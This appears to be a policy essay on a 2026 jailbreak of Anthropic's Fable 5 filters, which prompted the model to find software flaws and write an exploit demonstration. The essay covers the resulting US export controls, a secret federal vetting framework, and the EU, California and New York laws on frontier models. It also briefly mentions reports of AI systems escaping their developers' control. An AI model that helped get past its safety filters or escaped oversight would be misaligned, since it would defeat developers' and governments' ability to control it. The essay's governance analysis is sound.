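Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with automated filters that block dangerous requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

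Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the filters, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

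Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. the next day and required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and, as written, the British government's testers. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

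The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the administration set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

The finding took about a day to get from Jassy to a decision, while Britain's pandemic planners took years over theirs. That speed depended on who was calling. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI. A researcher without a chief executive to speak for the work might have reached nobody. People can act on a finding that has no designated owner if someone powerful takes it up, as happened here, but the next finding may not get the same attention.

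### How serious the finding was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous abilities.

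The cost-loss rule gives a rough test of whether to withdraw Fable. Suppose that withdrawing it for a few weeks costs Anthropic and its customers 200 million, and that leaving it online causes 2,000 million of extra damage if the jailbreak gives attackers help they cannot get elsewhere, but none if they can get the same help from other models. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the probability that attackers cannot get this help elsewhere is above 10%.

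On 12 June officials had a day-old report, warnings from several companies, and the developer's assurance that the problem was minor. A probability above 10% was defensible then, but became much harder to defend once people had tried the same task on other models. Based on these figures, a short suspension was reasonable but a long one was not. However, the most important comparison came from Anthropic, which badly wanted its models back.

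The government and the company also had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort those attacks need, and how easily others could discover the technique. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Agreeing on a scale in advance would have narrowed the argument in June, although a scale that companies write for themselves does not bind any government.

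Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

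During those weeks, the testers had influence they normally lack. The models would stay offline until the government was satisfied, so Anthropic had to answer the testers' objections. Lutnick's formal reason for lifting the controls was narrower. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches the wrong users. DW reported, based on a letter seen by Reuters, that he also pointed to Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

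Politics may explain some of what happened. After a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American business. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. If some officials already wanted controls, they may have used Amazon's report partly to justify them, which would be a symbolic use of the finding.

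### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody has published

The administration's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against a purely political explanation. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House, yet the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that the reason was the model's capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested it. OpenAI rated the model below Critical.

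OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent, because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. The limited preview lasted 13 days, while Anthropic's models were offline for nearly three weeks. OpenAI also received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. That difference may reflect favouritism, but it may also reflect timing, since GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and officials could delay it without a recall.

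In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after CAISI's tests. A White House official denied this, saying that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. If the official is right, nobody in government owned the decision to limit or release GPT-5.6, and officials could influence a release without being accountable for it.

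The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, which was supposed to settle how such cases would work. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* an exemption for some models that anyone can download. Such models may be less capable, but a government cannot recall one after people have copied it.

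On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview, so the biggest companies know rules that their smaller competitors do not.

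### Licence or emergency power

Critics with very different politics argue that the United States now licenses AI models without a licensing law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted this when Trump signed the order and considered the prediction confirmed by 26 June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, objects that the president can in effect set the standards, choose who gets early access and control the timing of releases without published rules. Conner says a president could use this power to give one party a new model before an election, or to delay a competitor of a company his family had invested in, but has no evidence that either has happened.

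The legal basis for the June order is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design export controls for software that the public uses over the internet. Earlier court decisions that treated published code as protected speech raise a further problem. No court tested the order's legal basis before Lutnick withdrew the letter.

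Officials defended the restrictions by saying that Mythos had passed a level no earlier model had reached, and that the government needed time to strengthen its own systems before other models did the same. A source familiar with their thinking said that Anthropic would have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access when it first heard of it. The Center for American Progress accepts part of this case. It says that the executive may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

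Some secrecy about the tests is also reasonable. A developer who knows the exact threshold can train a model to score just below it, and a detailed test could teach attackers which weaknesses to look for. These reasons apply much less to the procedure, because publishing the name of the deciding official, the deadline for an answer and the way to appeal would not help attackers.

The biggest difference between government AI evaluations and other findings that are advisory on paper but hard to ignore in practice is the right to challenge them. Ranchers in Oregon could sue over a wildlife agency's opinion. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a company that agrees to an informal request has no formal decision to challenge. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the real effect would be that companies stop defying the White House. A company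 that fears retaliation may comply even with a weak finding, and then nobody learns whether it would have survived scrutiny.

Two proposals would address parts of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards because they do not depend on developers for money. It also suggests that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's job by statute and give CAISI the lead on evaluation. An outside check would make errors in a finding less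 likely, while a statute could also determine who has to act on the finding.

### What the statutes require

Europe, California and New York have all passed laws on the most capable models. The table compares them with the executive order.

| | In force? | Who receives findings | What the recipient must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with full enforcement powers over these models since August 2026 | The European Commission | Supervise developers, with discretion over whether to intervene | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
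| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public | Collect reports and publish summaries | Only the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Oversee developers and report each year | Only the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | The NSA and other agencies | Decide whether a model is "covered" | Only the developer, unless officials use another power |

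The European law is the only one of the four that gives a public body explicit power to take a model off the market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in court.

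The Commission can halt sales after an adverse finding, but developers do not need its approval before release. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, so the alert is advisory.

Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that signing is voluntary and the code is not itself binding, though OpenAI has signed it. Signatories send the Commission a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must not proceed if a model exceeds it.

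The code contains the most explicit rules on risk ownership of any of these measures. A signatory has to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for checking that the other arrangements work. It can meet the requirement by giving oversight to a board committee and ownership to the executives, such as the head of research, who run the activities that create the risk. In this arrangement, an executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the work, and internal auditors check it. The signatory must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power.

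This covers the authority and resources that nominal owners usually lack. A head of research who owns the risk can change how the company trains a model, which a separate safety officer may be unable to do. But that person also wants the research to succeed, much as Britain's agriculture ministry wanted the cattle industry to prosper during the BSE crisis. Under the code, other people monitor the owner. Whether that works depends largely on how willing the Commission is to question a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

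California's law relies on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

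Disclosure makes a company's voluntary promise legally binding while it stands, but the company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.05% of the $2 billion that delaying a release would cost the company in the earlier example. The law is more likely to stop a company from hiding a finding than to make it give up a profitable release because of one.

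New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a national standard. If Congress did this without choosing a federal agency to receive the same reports, nobody would be responsible for reading them.

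### Proposals for a federal law

Several federal proposals would go further than disclosure. The Congressional Research Service points to H.R. 6356, which would require evaluations before the release of certain AI systems, and to a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. H.R. 6356 deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, which deals more directly with dangerous capabilities. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar them from releasing an advanced model if they refused, but it would not require the model to pass the tests before release.

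The Center for American Progress describes the newer Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set limits on government action. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto. Such a law would give an urgent finding an owner and require that owner to explain the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee plans to take up legislation on frontier AI. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

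Federal policy still depends on companies' cooperation. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

In November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would address the dangers of internal use, which a rule about public release misses, and would give reviewers about as long as METR has needed in the past. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan fits Anthropic's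 statement of 12 June, in which the company supported a power to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to keep out competitors. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. The concern has some force, because a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt the smaller company, but it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

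Large companies keep their advantage when the rules are informal, because they can send engineers to Washington for weeks and get a cabinet secretary on the phone. Three of them saw the draft of the administration's framework. If the rules were in a statute, a smaller developer could at least read them, and sue the government if officials ignored them.
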